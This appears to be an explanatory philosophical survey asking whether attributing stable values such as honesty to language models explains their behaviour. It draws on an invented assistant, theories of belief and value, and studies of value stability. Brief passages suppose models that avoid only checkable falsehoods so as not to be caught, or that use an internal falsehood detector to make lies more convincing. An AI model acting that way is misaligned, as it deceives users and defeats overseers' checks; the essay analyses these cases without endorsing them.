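# Whether attributing stable values to language models is needed to explain their behaviour

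## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. People who build, test or use these assistants often explain their behaviour by citing values. They might say that an assistant refused a request because it values honesty, or added a warning because it cares about avoiding harm. A value attribution is a statement of this kind, used to explain or predict what a model does. A value is a lasting tendency to count a kind of consideration for or against options across many different choices. A preference is narrower, since it ranks one particular option or outcome over another.

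Researchers can also explain a language model's behaviour by describing what its developers trained it on and rewarded it for, or by studying the computation inside it. The question is whether attributing values to the model explains anything that these two approaches leave unexplained.

### An invented example

In an invented case, a company that sells outdoor clothing gives its staff an AI assistant. On Monday a manager asks for an advert that calls a jacket waterproof, although the product sheet in the same message describes it as shower-resistant. The assistant writes "shower-resistant" and points out the change. On Tuesday a clerk asks for an e-mail telling a customer that her refund has gone out. The order record shows that nobody has sent it, so the assistant drafts an e-mail saying that the refund is still pending. On Wednesday a programmer asks for a code comment (a note for human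 readers, which the computer ignores) saying that a function has passed all its tests. The test log shows two failures. The assistant declines and offers a comment that mentions them.

The assistant may do this because the company puts an instruction before every request telling it never to state a falsehood. It may instead have learned the pattern in training, where truthful drafts earned approval and false ones did not. A third possibility is that the requests shift the model's internal activity along a direction that separates honest replies from dishonest ones. Or perhaps the assistant values honesty and counted the falsehood against each draft.

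All four explanations could be true together. Training could have produced the internal direction, the company's line could work through it, and the value could be a name for the whole arrangement. The worry is that the other three explanations may account for the behaviour without the value.

### How an assistant comes to write anything

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train the model on a very large body of text (books, news articles, code, forum conversations) to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, describes the result as a model of the statistical distribution of tokens in human writing. Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" gets "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely to follow.

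Pretraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network acts on the others. An automatic procedure sets all of the billions of weights, so, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it is hard to work out what any single one is for.

Pretraining alone does not make a model a conversational partner. Shanahan explains that developers can get it to act as one by having software put a hidden passage before the user's question. The passage introduces a dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, and the model continues the agent's side. The prompt is the whole text the model receives before it writes. On Monday, the invented assistant's prompt contained the product sheet, the manager's request and any standing instructions from the company.

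Post-training then turns the text predictor into a more dependable assistant. Developers give the model dialogues and adjust its weights so that the replies they prefer become more likely. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on the research blog of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes this as reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and making inaccurate or harmful ones rarer. Marks and colleagues regard the assistant as a persona, a character that the model has learned to write. They call it "fraught" to attribute values to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the character, much as readers do with people in a story. Which of the two could hold a value depends on what it is to hold one, and theories differ on that.

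The last term is internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each unit in its network takes on a number that depends on the prompt and the weights. Together, these numbers define a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction is a line along which that point can move. Researchers can steer a model by pushing its activity along a direction while it runs, then observe how the output changes. Marks and colleagues cite steering experiments in which adding activity associated with sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm produced the matching behaviour in an assistant.

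In the invented case, the weights stay the same from Monday to Wednesday, while the prompts and the internal activity differ. The three refusals must therefore be alike because of the weights or something the prompts share. The obvious candidate is the company's standing instruction, which is also the easiest to check, by deleting it and repeating the requests. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats changing a prompt as a causal intervention on the model, like changing its weights or activity but at a different level of the system. If the assistant produces falsehoods without the instruction, it was following that instruction and a value of honesty has little left to explain, so the more interesting case is the one in which it still refuses.

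### Three kinds of explanation

A training account explains why a model with a particular training history tends to write a particular sort of text. Such an account can be specific. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe how researchers predicted from the aim of pretraining alone that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string of words or digits, even in tasks where commonness ought not to matter. The paper reports that when GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. This is probably because people write "30" more often. Researchers could predict this kind of effect without looking inside the model or considering what it wanted.

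Shanahan explains post-training in the same way. He imagines a divisive politician, Boris Frump, and a model that must continue the words "Boris Frump is a". After pretraining alone, it might produce a compliment or an insult. After post-training with raters who favour neutrality, it produces something like "a well-known politician". On Shanahan's reading, the model still produces the likeliest continuation, but words that users and raters would approve of have become more likely. The advert can be explained similarly, since "shower-resistant" is the continuation that raters would have approved of, given a product sheet that contradicts "waterproof". Shanahan was writing in 2022 and early 2023 about much simpler assistants than today's, but the form of the explanation does not depend on that.

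A mechanistic account instead explains what happens inside the model between the manager's request and the word "shower-resistant". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this "explaining why by explaining how", a phrase from the philosophy of science. For the invented assistant, a good mechanistic account would identify the parts of the network that register the conflict between sheet and request, trace their effect on the choice of words, and show that interfering with them changes the advert.

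Attributing a value to a model belongs to the remaining kind of explanation, which cites a psychological state. It identifies what the advert, the e-mail and the code comment have in common from the assistant's side, and it gives us an expectation of what the assistant will do on Thursday, when somebody asks for a misleading press release. The evidence for it is mostly behavioural. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) acknowledges that researchers typically infer a model's values from what it does rather than observing them directly. Because a model's answers vary when the same query is repeated, the paper treats the expression of a value as a distribution rather than a fixed point.

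Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a single inferred state, a model's degree of belief, predicts its outputs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, and how a social science experiment will turn out. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, some probability estimates and some decisions. They inferred the degree of belief, expressed as a single number, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put outputs in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

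The result shows that a psychological description can be useful for prediction. Extending it to values would take further work, because Smolin and Wilder inferred a new number for each patient, game or experiment, whereas a value of honesty would have to be the same on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A state that predicts well may also still be shorthand. Shanahan makes this point using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, the strategy of interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. People take that stance when they say that a phone "thinks" they are in the car park. This is harmless because everyone knows that the phrase stands in for processes they don't want to follow in detail. Someone who does follow them may no longer need the phrase.

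This three-part division resembles one that cognitive scientists already use. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Ku and colleagues apply his scheme to language models, with the training objective at the top, representations in the middle, and weights and units at the bottom. A mechanistic account, as defined here, can draw on the middle and bottom levels. Values have no level of their own in the scheme. One could place them at the top, as part of the assistant's goals, or in the middle, as something the model represents. Much of the dispute about value attributions is over whether values add anything to what those levels already contain.

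### Three grades of explanatory need

The question "Does the value explain the behaviour?" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A value is *relevant* to a behaviour if the behaviour would have differed without it. This counterfactual test comes from the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon, who used it to answer Gilbert Harman's challenge that moral facts play no part in explaining what people observe and believe. In the version in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, an assumption is irrelevant to a fact only if, had the assumption been false, the fact would still have come about and we could have explained it equally well. By this test, the value the assistant places on honesty is relevant if the assistant would have called the jacket waterproof without it, but not if the company's standing line would have stopped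 the assistant anyway.

That verdict can mislead when the line and the value are both present and either would be enough to prevent the falsehood. If one is removed, the other still prevents it, so the test wrongly finds neither relevant. The remedy is to remove one for good before testing the other. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, surveys the test's limitations in the moral case and argues separately that moral properties are indispensable, which suggests that showing something is relevant is quite different from showing it is indispensable.

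A value attribution is *superior* if it explains more than its rivals, or explains the same things more simply. Suppose the training records contain thousands of truthful adverts and e-mails that raters approved, but nothing about code comments. A training account that only lists what the raters rewarded explains why the model is truthful in adverts and e-mails, but not in code comments. The value attribution explains all three. But it must also be compared with stronger rivals. A fuller training account would add that the effects of rewarding truthfulness in some tasks tend to spread to others. If that account can predict when they spread, it may explain the behaviour as well as the value attribution does, or better.

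Roberts, in *Explanatory Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics and Philosophy of Mathematics*, offers two marks of a good explanation. It picks out the features of a case that matter to the outcome, and those features matter in the same way in similar cases. In her example, someone throws a handful of sticks spinning into the air. If we froze them as they fell, more would be near the horizontal than near the vertical. A list of the forces on every stick would account for this throw but not for another with a little more spin, although the sticks would again lie mostly flat. Geometry explains both throws, because a stick can lie roughly flat in far more ways than it can stand roughly upright. A unit-by-unit record of the model's activity on Monday is like the list of forces. The record would no longer apply if the jacket were changed to a tent, while "it values honesty" still would.

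A value is *indispensable* if no account that omits it explains the same facts. This is a far stronger claim than superiority, since it covers accounts that nobody has yet thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (1998) notes that, by a theorem of the logician William Craig, every entity would be dispensable if eliminating it from a theory were enough. The remaining theory must also be attractive, meaning that it is simple, unifies its subject and explains. Roberts similarly holds that a property is indispensable when removing it makes the explanation worse. A bare table of prompts and replies that does not mention honesty therefore does not show that honesty is dispensable, because the table explains nothing.

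A value can be relevant to an explanation and still be dispensable. Suppose researchers find a single direction in the invented assistant's internal activity that is strong on all three days. When they weaken it, the assistant writes "waterproof", announces the refund and certifies the failing function. The direction's strength predicts what the assistant does with press releases, tents and job references, and the training records show how it arose. The value is relevant if an assistant without it would have lacked the direction, or had it only weakly, and so would have written the falsehoods. But an account that cites only the direction and its history explains every refusal, and generalises to new tasks as readily as the value attribution does. So even if the value is relevant, it is not indispensable, and citing it may not even give a superior explanation unless "it values honesty" is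 simpler in some way that matters.

One could conclude from this either that there is no value or that the value turned out to be the direction. The three grades are consistent with both conclusions.

### Consciousness and good values

A value, as defined above, is a tendency in how considerations count, so an assistant could have one whether or not it is conscious. Smolin and Wilder quote a similar standard for beliefs and desires, under which a system has them if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This standard does not mention consciousness either. Someone who thinks only a conscious being can value anything can use another word for the tendency and still ask whether it is needed to explain the advert.

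Whether the values are good is also a separate question. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) distinguish reasonable values, which fall within a range acceptable in a pluralistic society, from coherent values, where an agent's choice in one situation fits with its choice in another. They argue that trust requires both. Explaining behaviour does not require both. If the invented assistant had put sales first, and had written "waterproof", "refund sent" and "all tests passed" whenever the company stood to gain, its users would have had good reason to complain, but the value attribution would still have had to be compared with the same rival explanations and put through the same three tests.

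## What it is for a language model to hold a value

The invented assistant's three refusals could have several causes that are easy to mistake for values. It helps to separate these causes before comparing theories of what it is to hold a value.

### Values and their neighbours

On Monday the assistant ranked "shower-resistant" above "waterproof". An assistant could have this preference for many reasons. It might mark a draft down for being false or for risking customer complaints, or it might copy the product sheet. We can tell these reasons apart by changing the case. If the manager explains that the sheet is out of date and the jacket is waterproof, the copying assistant still writes "shower-resistant". If instead the text is an internal memo that no customer will see, an assistant that only avoids complaints no longer has a reason to avoid "waterproof".

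A goal is an outcome to achieve, such as sending the customer's e-mail before noon. Once the e-mail has been sent, the goal is over. A value has no such end point, and it can affect how an assistant pursues many different goals.

An assistant that is merely following an instruction stops behaving that way when the instruction is removed. But an assistant that follows every instruction it receives may value obedience. If so, deleting the company's instruction about falsehoods would end the honest drafts but leave that value intact.

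Reward is the score a reply receives during training. It is not used once the assistant is deployed, and it does not determine which considerations the assistant learns to weigh. For example, raters who catch only the falsehoods they can check against a document will give the same scores to an assistant that avoids falsehood and to one that avoids getting caught.

Honesty can also be a moral property. Calling the jacket waterproof would have been misleading whatever anyone valued. An assistant that can only copy sentences from accurate records writes honestly without weighing anything. An assistant that does count falsehood against a draft may still write a dishonest advert if it gives more weight to the manager's displeasure. So "it refused because the advert would have been dishonest", "it refused because it is honest" and "it refused because it values honesty" are different explanations,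 and only the last attributes a value to the assistant.

### Dispositions and interpretation

Philosophers have mostly developed their theories for beliefs and desires, so the theories need some adaptation to apply to values. The definition of a value as a lasting tendency is closest to dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes this as the view that believing or desiring something means having a suitable set of dispositions across various actual and possible circumstances. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, someone desires an outcome if they are disposed to act in ways that would produce it if their beliefs were true. Tuesday's e-mail is therefore evidence of a desire to be truthful only if the assistant believed the refund had not been sent. If it had misread the record and believed the refund had been sent, the same desire would have led it to announce the refund.

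*AI Wellbeing* also distinguishes narrow dispositionalism from a wide kind that includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. Someone who thinks that valuing honesty involves feeling uneasy about lying accepts the wide kind, and must decide whether the assistant feels anything before attributing the value to it. On the narrow kind, the assistant values honesty if, over a wide range of tasks, it is disposed to choose the option it takes to be more truthful and to give up some speed, sales or approval to do so. The attribution fails if the assistant lacks that disposition in a large share of ordinary tasks. It also fails if the assistant keeps refusing when honesty no longer gives it a reason to. For example, an assistant that writes "shower-resistant" even when the sheet and the manager agree on "waterproof" is showing a habit of understatement rather than a commitment to honesty.

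Interpretivism builds on Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent. Interpretivists hold that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a thing for which this strategy works well enough. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say this means, roughly, that the hypothesis that the system has these states must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and make sufficiently accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise.

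An interpretivist therefore has to compare explanations, whereas a dispositionalist can decide by examining the assistant alone. "It repeats whatever the newest document in the prompt says" is about as simple an explanation as "it values honesty". If the first explanation also predicted the replies more accurately, an interpretivist would conclude that the assistant did not value honesty.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers notes that most philosophers do not think behaviour is enough for belief, however easy it is to interpret (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). He therefore says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as having the belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. This approach, which he calls quasi-interpretivism, borrows the interpretivist's definition without adopting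 the theory, so it leaves open whether the system has real beliefs. One could define a quasi-value similarly, and only behaviour that did not fit the interpretation would refute the claim that a model has one.

Chalmers admits that such states are "cheap". Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the flat. Congdon objects that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about its user, so the vocabulary doesn't distinguish a modern language model from much simpler systems. This objection is fair if the aim is to learn what kind of thing the assistant is. But such a weak requirement is useful if the aim is to explain behaviour, because people who disagree about minds can agree that the assistant has a quasi-value of honesty and then ask how much of its behaviour that quasi-value predicts.

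### Internal representations and dispositions to act

For representationalists, a system that believes something must also have an internal state that represents what it believes and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, associate this view with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act.

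They find the evidence for representations strong. They draw five conditions for representation from competing theories: the internal state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and arise from selection, such as evolution or training. Their main example is a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

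A probe could succeed by using information that the model doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in an earlier version of the paper that, to rule this out, researchers edit the model's activity so that it encodes a different board, then check whether the output changes to match.

A language model can detect falsehoods without valuing honesty. Suppose a probe can tell from the model's internal activity whether a draft is false, and editing that activity changes the draft. The model could be using this internal state to make its lies more convincing. For the state to be part of valuing honesty, it has to make the model less inclined to choose false drafts.

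Values also differ from beliefs in that they cannot be tested for accuracy. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set for a representation to count as a belief, including accuracy and coherence. Researchers can test accuracy by comparing the probe's output with the real board. A value could be more or less coherent, but valuing honesty is not a claim that could be true or false, so researchers have to look for evidence in how the state affects choices.

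Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have dispositions to act. AI agents that write software can break a large task into parts and revise their plans when something fails, which looks like pursuing a goal. But the goal comes from the user's prompt, each session starts with no memory of the last, and the tendencies that post-training creates can change when someone words a question slightly differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious objection to attributing beliefs and desires to models.

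Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies to the worry that a model seems to want different things in different sessions. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to write poetry and another, the next day, wants to win at chess, or a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain both. On the first reply, models could have desires but not values, because a tendency that disappears when the chat ends is not a lasting one. On the second, the assistant would have a value, but not the value of honesty that people attribute to it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have anything like enduring values. A representationalist would stop attributing honesty to the assistant if it turned out to have no state of the right kind, or one that did not steadily guide its choices.

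### Shorthand and played characters

Shanahan is more sceptical. He separates the bare model (the network and its weights) from the whole system that a person talks to. He argues that it is a category mistake to say the bare model knows facts just because it can predict words. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, is not knowing a fact about the world. He thinks the whole system is at least the kind of thing that could have beliefs, but that a simple question-answering system still lacks them because it can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do.

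If this is right, honesty is harder to attribute than most values, because an assistant with no grasp of falsehood cannot count falsehood against a draft. But Shanahan allows that a system that did more than converse might qualify. The invented assistant would be a better candidate if it could run the programmer's tests and compare the code comment with the result.

Shanahan also says that asking whether something "really" has a belief means asking whether we would still want to use the word "belief" once we knew more about the thing. By the same test, "it values honesty" is mere shorthand if people would stop saying it once they learned how the assistant arrived at "shower-resistant".

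A related view is that when we attribute values to a language model, we are describing a character it plays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed this view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), and Berger and Dung examine it alongside competing views in *Mask or Mind?* (2026). We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he took him for Claudius, without supposing that the actor believed this. In the same way, the assistant is a part that the model plays. If a prompt tells a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, it is the character, not the model, that intends to deceive. An attribution to a character is wrong when it doesn't fit what the character says and does.

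The view that the model itself has no values is harder to refute. Shanahan and his co-authors describe a model's behaviour as "role play all the way down". Berger and Dung point out that role-play is by nature hard to distinguish from intentional behaviour, and that it is often unclear what role-play views predict. They add that Shanahan later suggested a softer reading, on which attributing beliefs and desires may be the best way to interpret some systems built on language models.

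### An argument from invented names

Lederman and Mahowald give an argument that models do have beliefs, desires and intentions, which philosophers call attitudes. Its steps are these:

1. A language model can make up a new name and use it to refer to something.
2. The name does not get its reference from the model's training text, because nobody there used it for that thing.
3. The hypothesis that the model intends the name to refer to that thing explains what it writes more simply, and predicts more, than explanations without attitudes.
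4. If interpretivism is true, a system has the attitudes that explain its behaviour well.
5. Interpretivism has some chance of being true.
6. So cases of this kind should raise our confidence that language models have attitudes.

In one example, GPT-4 was asked to pick a historical person and describe them truthfully under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Supposing that the model intends this reference also lets us predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

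Lederman and Mahowald argue against the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on meaning that people have already created. A defender of that view might say that the name "Marion Starlight" in a model's text gets its reference from the intentions of the raters who gave feedback, the developers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without rater feedback could probably do the task too, and that the same model would produce the same meaningful text if its developers had built it for another purpose. The name would still refer if the prompt had come about by chance, with no user behind it. They think the appeal to readers is the most promising, but it does not easily explain why words formed in sand by the wind mean nothing. A critic can still deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody, but would then have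 to deny meaning to text that appears to have it.

Interpretivists don't have to attribute attitudes to everything. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts better across other circumstances. But explaining why someone buys coffee in terms of cell biology would be far more complicated than saying "she wanted coffee and believed this was how to get it", without enough extra accuracy to make up for it.

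Suppose someone gives interpretivism a 30% chance of being true. They think the Starlight case raises the probability that models have attitudes from 50% to 80% if interpretivism is true, and changes nothing if it is false. The case should then raise their overall confidence that models have attitudes by only nine percentage points (0.3 × 0.3).

The interpretivist part of the argument extends to values. If "it values honesty" explains the assistant's behaviour well, an interpretivist should accept that it has the value. The Starlight case provides no such evidence, because an intention about one name in one conversation is enough to explain it, just as a wish for coffee explains one purchase without any lasting love of coffee. The argument from new names also depends on the name having no source in the training text, but that text is full of people telling the truth and praising others for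 it, and post-training rewards truthful replies. Someone who thinks of models as libraries can therefore say that an assistant's honesty is second-hand, like the meaning of a photocopied page.

An interpretivist can answer that it doesn't matter where a value came from, since people also learn honesty from others. This is a good reply, but it lacks the advantage of the naming case, where the behaviour was hard to explain on the library view. The argument for attributing values then depends on whether doing so predicts choices across many tasks. If the only evidence that the assistant values honesty is the refusals that the value is supposed to explain, attributing the value explains no more than saying that an apple falls because it desires to.

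### Whether a value has to be useful

For an interpretivist, part of having a value is that attributing it helps explain behaviour, so asking whether the attribution explains the assistant's behaviour well enough is the same as asking whether it is true. The attribution can meet this standard while falling well short of being indispensable. Lederman and Mahowald accept that physics could presumably explain everything people do, but think beliefs remain useful because they make prediction so much easier. A training or mechanistic account would therefore undermine the attribution only if it predicted the assistant's choices about as well and was nearly as easy to use.

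For a representationalist, whether the assistant values honesty is a separate question from whether attributing that value helps explain or predict what it does. The assistant might have a state that registers falsehood and counts against false drafts, and so value honesty, even though the company's standing instruction was enough to explain Monday's refusal. Or it might have three unconnected habits, one for adverts, one for e-mails and one for code comments, and no state that they share. "It values honesty" might still predict every reply. The representationalist would call that attribution useful but false, whereas the interpretivist would call it true.

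Chalmers's quasi-values separate the questions in another way. Whether the assistant has a quasi-value depends only on its behaviour, and an assistant that has one may or may not also have a real value. On Shanahan's original view, talking about a chatbot's values can be useful even though the model has none. Narrow dispositionalists can say that an assistant refuses because of its value, much as a glass breaks because it is fragile. That explanation implies that the refusal was no accident, but it doesn't identify what inside the assistant produced it. Two people who agree about all the evidence may therefore disagree about whether values are needed to explain it, because they disagree about what a value is.

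### What the value would belong to

According to Congdon, Chalmers considers four candidates for the thing a user talks to. One is the model, but its weights are only numbers and do nothing until a machine runs them. Another is the machine, but each machine serves many conversations, and a conversation can move between machines without the user noticing. The third is a "virtual instance", one running copy of a model spread over several machines, but a company can switch models halfway through a conversation without seeming to replace the thing the user is talking to. Chalmers settles on the fourth, the thread, which is the series of processing steps in one conversation, each of which receives the record of the conversation so far.

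A thread is virtual rather than fictional. Unlike a fictional character such as Frodo, a language model responds to what a reader says to it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* presents Chalmers's comparison of a thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which exists on many machines around the world, and argues that virtual things are as real as everyday ones.

Values are less natural to attribute to threads than beliefs and intentions are. Monday's, Tuesday's and Wednesday's requests belong to three conversations, so no single thread refuses all three. Each thread might have its own tendency to count falsehood against a draft, but something outside the threads has to explain why these tendencies are alike. The weights are the obvious candidate, and Chalmers's objection to them is weaker for values, because something can hold a value while it is inactive. A sleeping person, for example, still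 values honesty. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly place a model's standing representations in its weights and its current ones in its activity.

Honesty is hard to attribute to a model's weights, because the same weights can also produce dishonest characters. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a language model does not start out committed to any particular set of beliefs, and that the text so far narrows down the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author. That is a reason to attribute the value to a persona, as Marks and colleagues do. An honest persona can appear in every conversation, so its values can last. "The assistant values honesty" is therefore best read as a claim about the persona.

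### A thermostat, an actor and a model

A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on whenever the room is colder. No account has to give it a value, since it makes only one kind of choice, based only on temperature, but the accounts disagree about whether it has a desire. Stalnaker's definition seems to allow one, because the thermostat is disposed to bring the room to 20°C if its reading is correct. Chalmers's example of a vacuum cleaner suggests that it has a quasi-desire. An interpretivist can deny that it has a desire, because the wiring explains its behaviour just as simply and also predicts what happens when a wire comes loose. To a representationalist, the sensor carries information that affects the switch, but the thermostat doesn't reason with that information. Shanahan would treat "it wants the room warmer" as a harmless figure of speech.

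An actor who plays a poisoner every night behaves for two hours like someone who values cruelty. But if the fire alarm rang, he would help the audience to the exits. Such dispositions are evidence that he doesn't value cruelty, and an interpretivist who knows about them will explain his lines by a wish to perform well. Someone who saw only the play would get this wrong, so the quality of an interpretation depends on the range of behaviour it is based on. Representationalists can add that the actor represents the poisoner's aims without adopting them. Any cruelty therefore belongs to the character, which Shanahan's view also implies.

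A model told to play a villain is the hardest case. Congdon observes that such a prompt reverses the model's quasi-beliefs at once, and doubts that anything so easily reversed is a psychological state. But a director can change an actor's lines just as quickly without changing what the actor believes. Dispositionalists and interpretivists would look at what the model does when something real interrupts the scene. Suppose the user writes, partway through, that a child has just swallowed bleach. If the model drops the part and gives proper advice, the hypothesis that it is doing as the user asked, within limits, predicts its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it values cruelty. If it stays in character and tells the user to do nothing, that is evidence of cruelty during that conversation, but not yet of a lasting value. Chalmers could attribute a quasi-desire to do harm to the thread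 without attributing it to the model. A representationalist would ask whether the state that normally counts against harm was still active during the scene, and whether the model was using it. If all of a model's behaviour is role-play, a model that breaks off to help has only switched from playing the villain to playing the helpful assistant.

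## How stable the values that models express are

A value is a lasting tendency, so a model can hold one only if its choices stay similar when circumstances change. Stability is how much an expressed value stays the same under such changes. Researchers have tested it by rewording a choice, changing the task in which the model makes it, strengthening or weakening an option, and giving the model a role to play. A model that is stable under one of these changes may be unstable under another.

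### Kinds of stability

Rewording a choice doesn't change the facts. Suppose the manager asks the invented assistant to "call the jacket waterproof" one week and to "describe the jacket as waterproof" the next, and the assistant objects only to the first request. Both requests involve the same falsehood, so the wording explains the refusal better than honesty does.

The deployment context is the task the model is performing when it makes the choice, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. If the model counted falsehood against an advert but not against a news article, saying that it values honesty would lose much of its advantage over listing what the raters rewarded.

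If a consideration counts against an option, a stronger form of it should too. Suppose the assistant won't call a shower-resistant jacket waterproof but will call a paper jacket waterproof. The claim about the paper jacket is further from the truth, so something other than falsehood probably explains the refusal.

Behaviour in an assigned role is harder to interpret. If a manager tells an assistant to write as a crooked salesman and it falsely calls a jacket waterproof, the lie may reflect only that persona and not be evidence of how honest the assistant usually is.

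A model's answers can also change when the prompt and settings stay the same, because models normally pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. At temperature 0, a model picks the most likely token each time, so it nearly always repeats its answer. At temperature 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Any test of stability has to allow for this variation.

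### Questionnaires

Early tests used questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to Your Role!*, gave models a standard values questionnaire after simulated conversations on different topics. Some model families gave much steadier answers than others, and answers were not very stable when models had to play particular people.

In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four models with seven to nine billion weights each. On one questionnaire, each model rated how similar it was to the people in 40 short portraits, using a six-point scale. Over ten repeats, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every portrait, while Mistral-7B never changed an answer. But Mistral-7B's answers depended strongly on wording, and its agreement with its usual answers fell to about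 21% after minor changes to the prompt.

The same models were more consistent when they chose between two actions or values in a described situation, although Llama-3-8B tended to pick whichever option came second. When Du and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama-3-8B kept its usual choice of value only 52% of the time.

Answers that vary in this way might still have a stable centre. *Do LLMs Have Values?* argues that they do, based on 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, which it maps in a space of ten basic human values. Each model's answers cluster closely in that space, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the respondents of any one country. This comparison makes the models look too stable, because it measures them against the differences between many people, each of whom may vary very little. The paper's evidence that answers change when a query is repeated comes from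 a task that hardly involves values, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji for a tweet. More than half of the queries got inconsistent answers over five runs.

### The utility model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, replaced rating scales with forced choices. They gave models two statements about the world and asked which state of affairs they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They wrote 500 such outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and tested 23 models on them. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure to select the most informative ones, mainly pairs where the preference looked close or where an outcome had few comparisons so far. For most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

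A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. This works exactly only if the preferences are transitive, meaning that a model which prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Real choices are less tidy, and the same model may pick x seven times out of ten. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance of choosing x is the chance that x's utility comes out higher than y's on that occasion:

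P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose saving a museum has a mean of 1.0, receiving a kayak has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. Dividing the difference in means (0.6) by the square root of the summed variances (1) gives 0.6, so the predicted probability that the model chooses the museum is Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. A computer searches for the means and variances that best predict the model's choices.

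Only the differences between means affect the predictions. Adding 10 to every mean would not change the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero, and "twice the utility" has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point.

Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted models' choices more accurately as the models grew larger and more capable. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

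Their rewording tests support this, but only for the kinds of changes they tried. They translated the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, labelled the options "Red" and "Blue", and put long software logs before the question. The utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

The order of the options caused more trouble, because some models pick "A" for certain pairs whichever outcome it labels. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference, and they average over both orders, which turns it into a 50–50 split. In support, they show that averaging makes the utility model's predictions much more accurate. But averaging would improve the predictions whatever caused the habit, because utilities for outcomes cannot represent a bias towards a letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences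 of Language Models* (2026) is stricter and requires models to be tested and found free of such habits before their choices are interpreted as stable preferences. A model that is indifferent and unbiased should give each label half of the probability. The habit becomes rarer as models grow.

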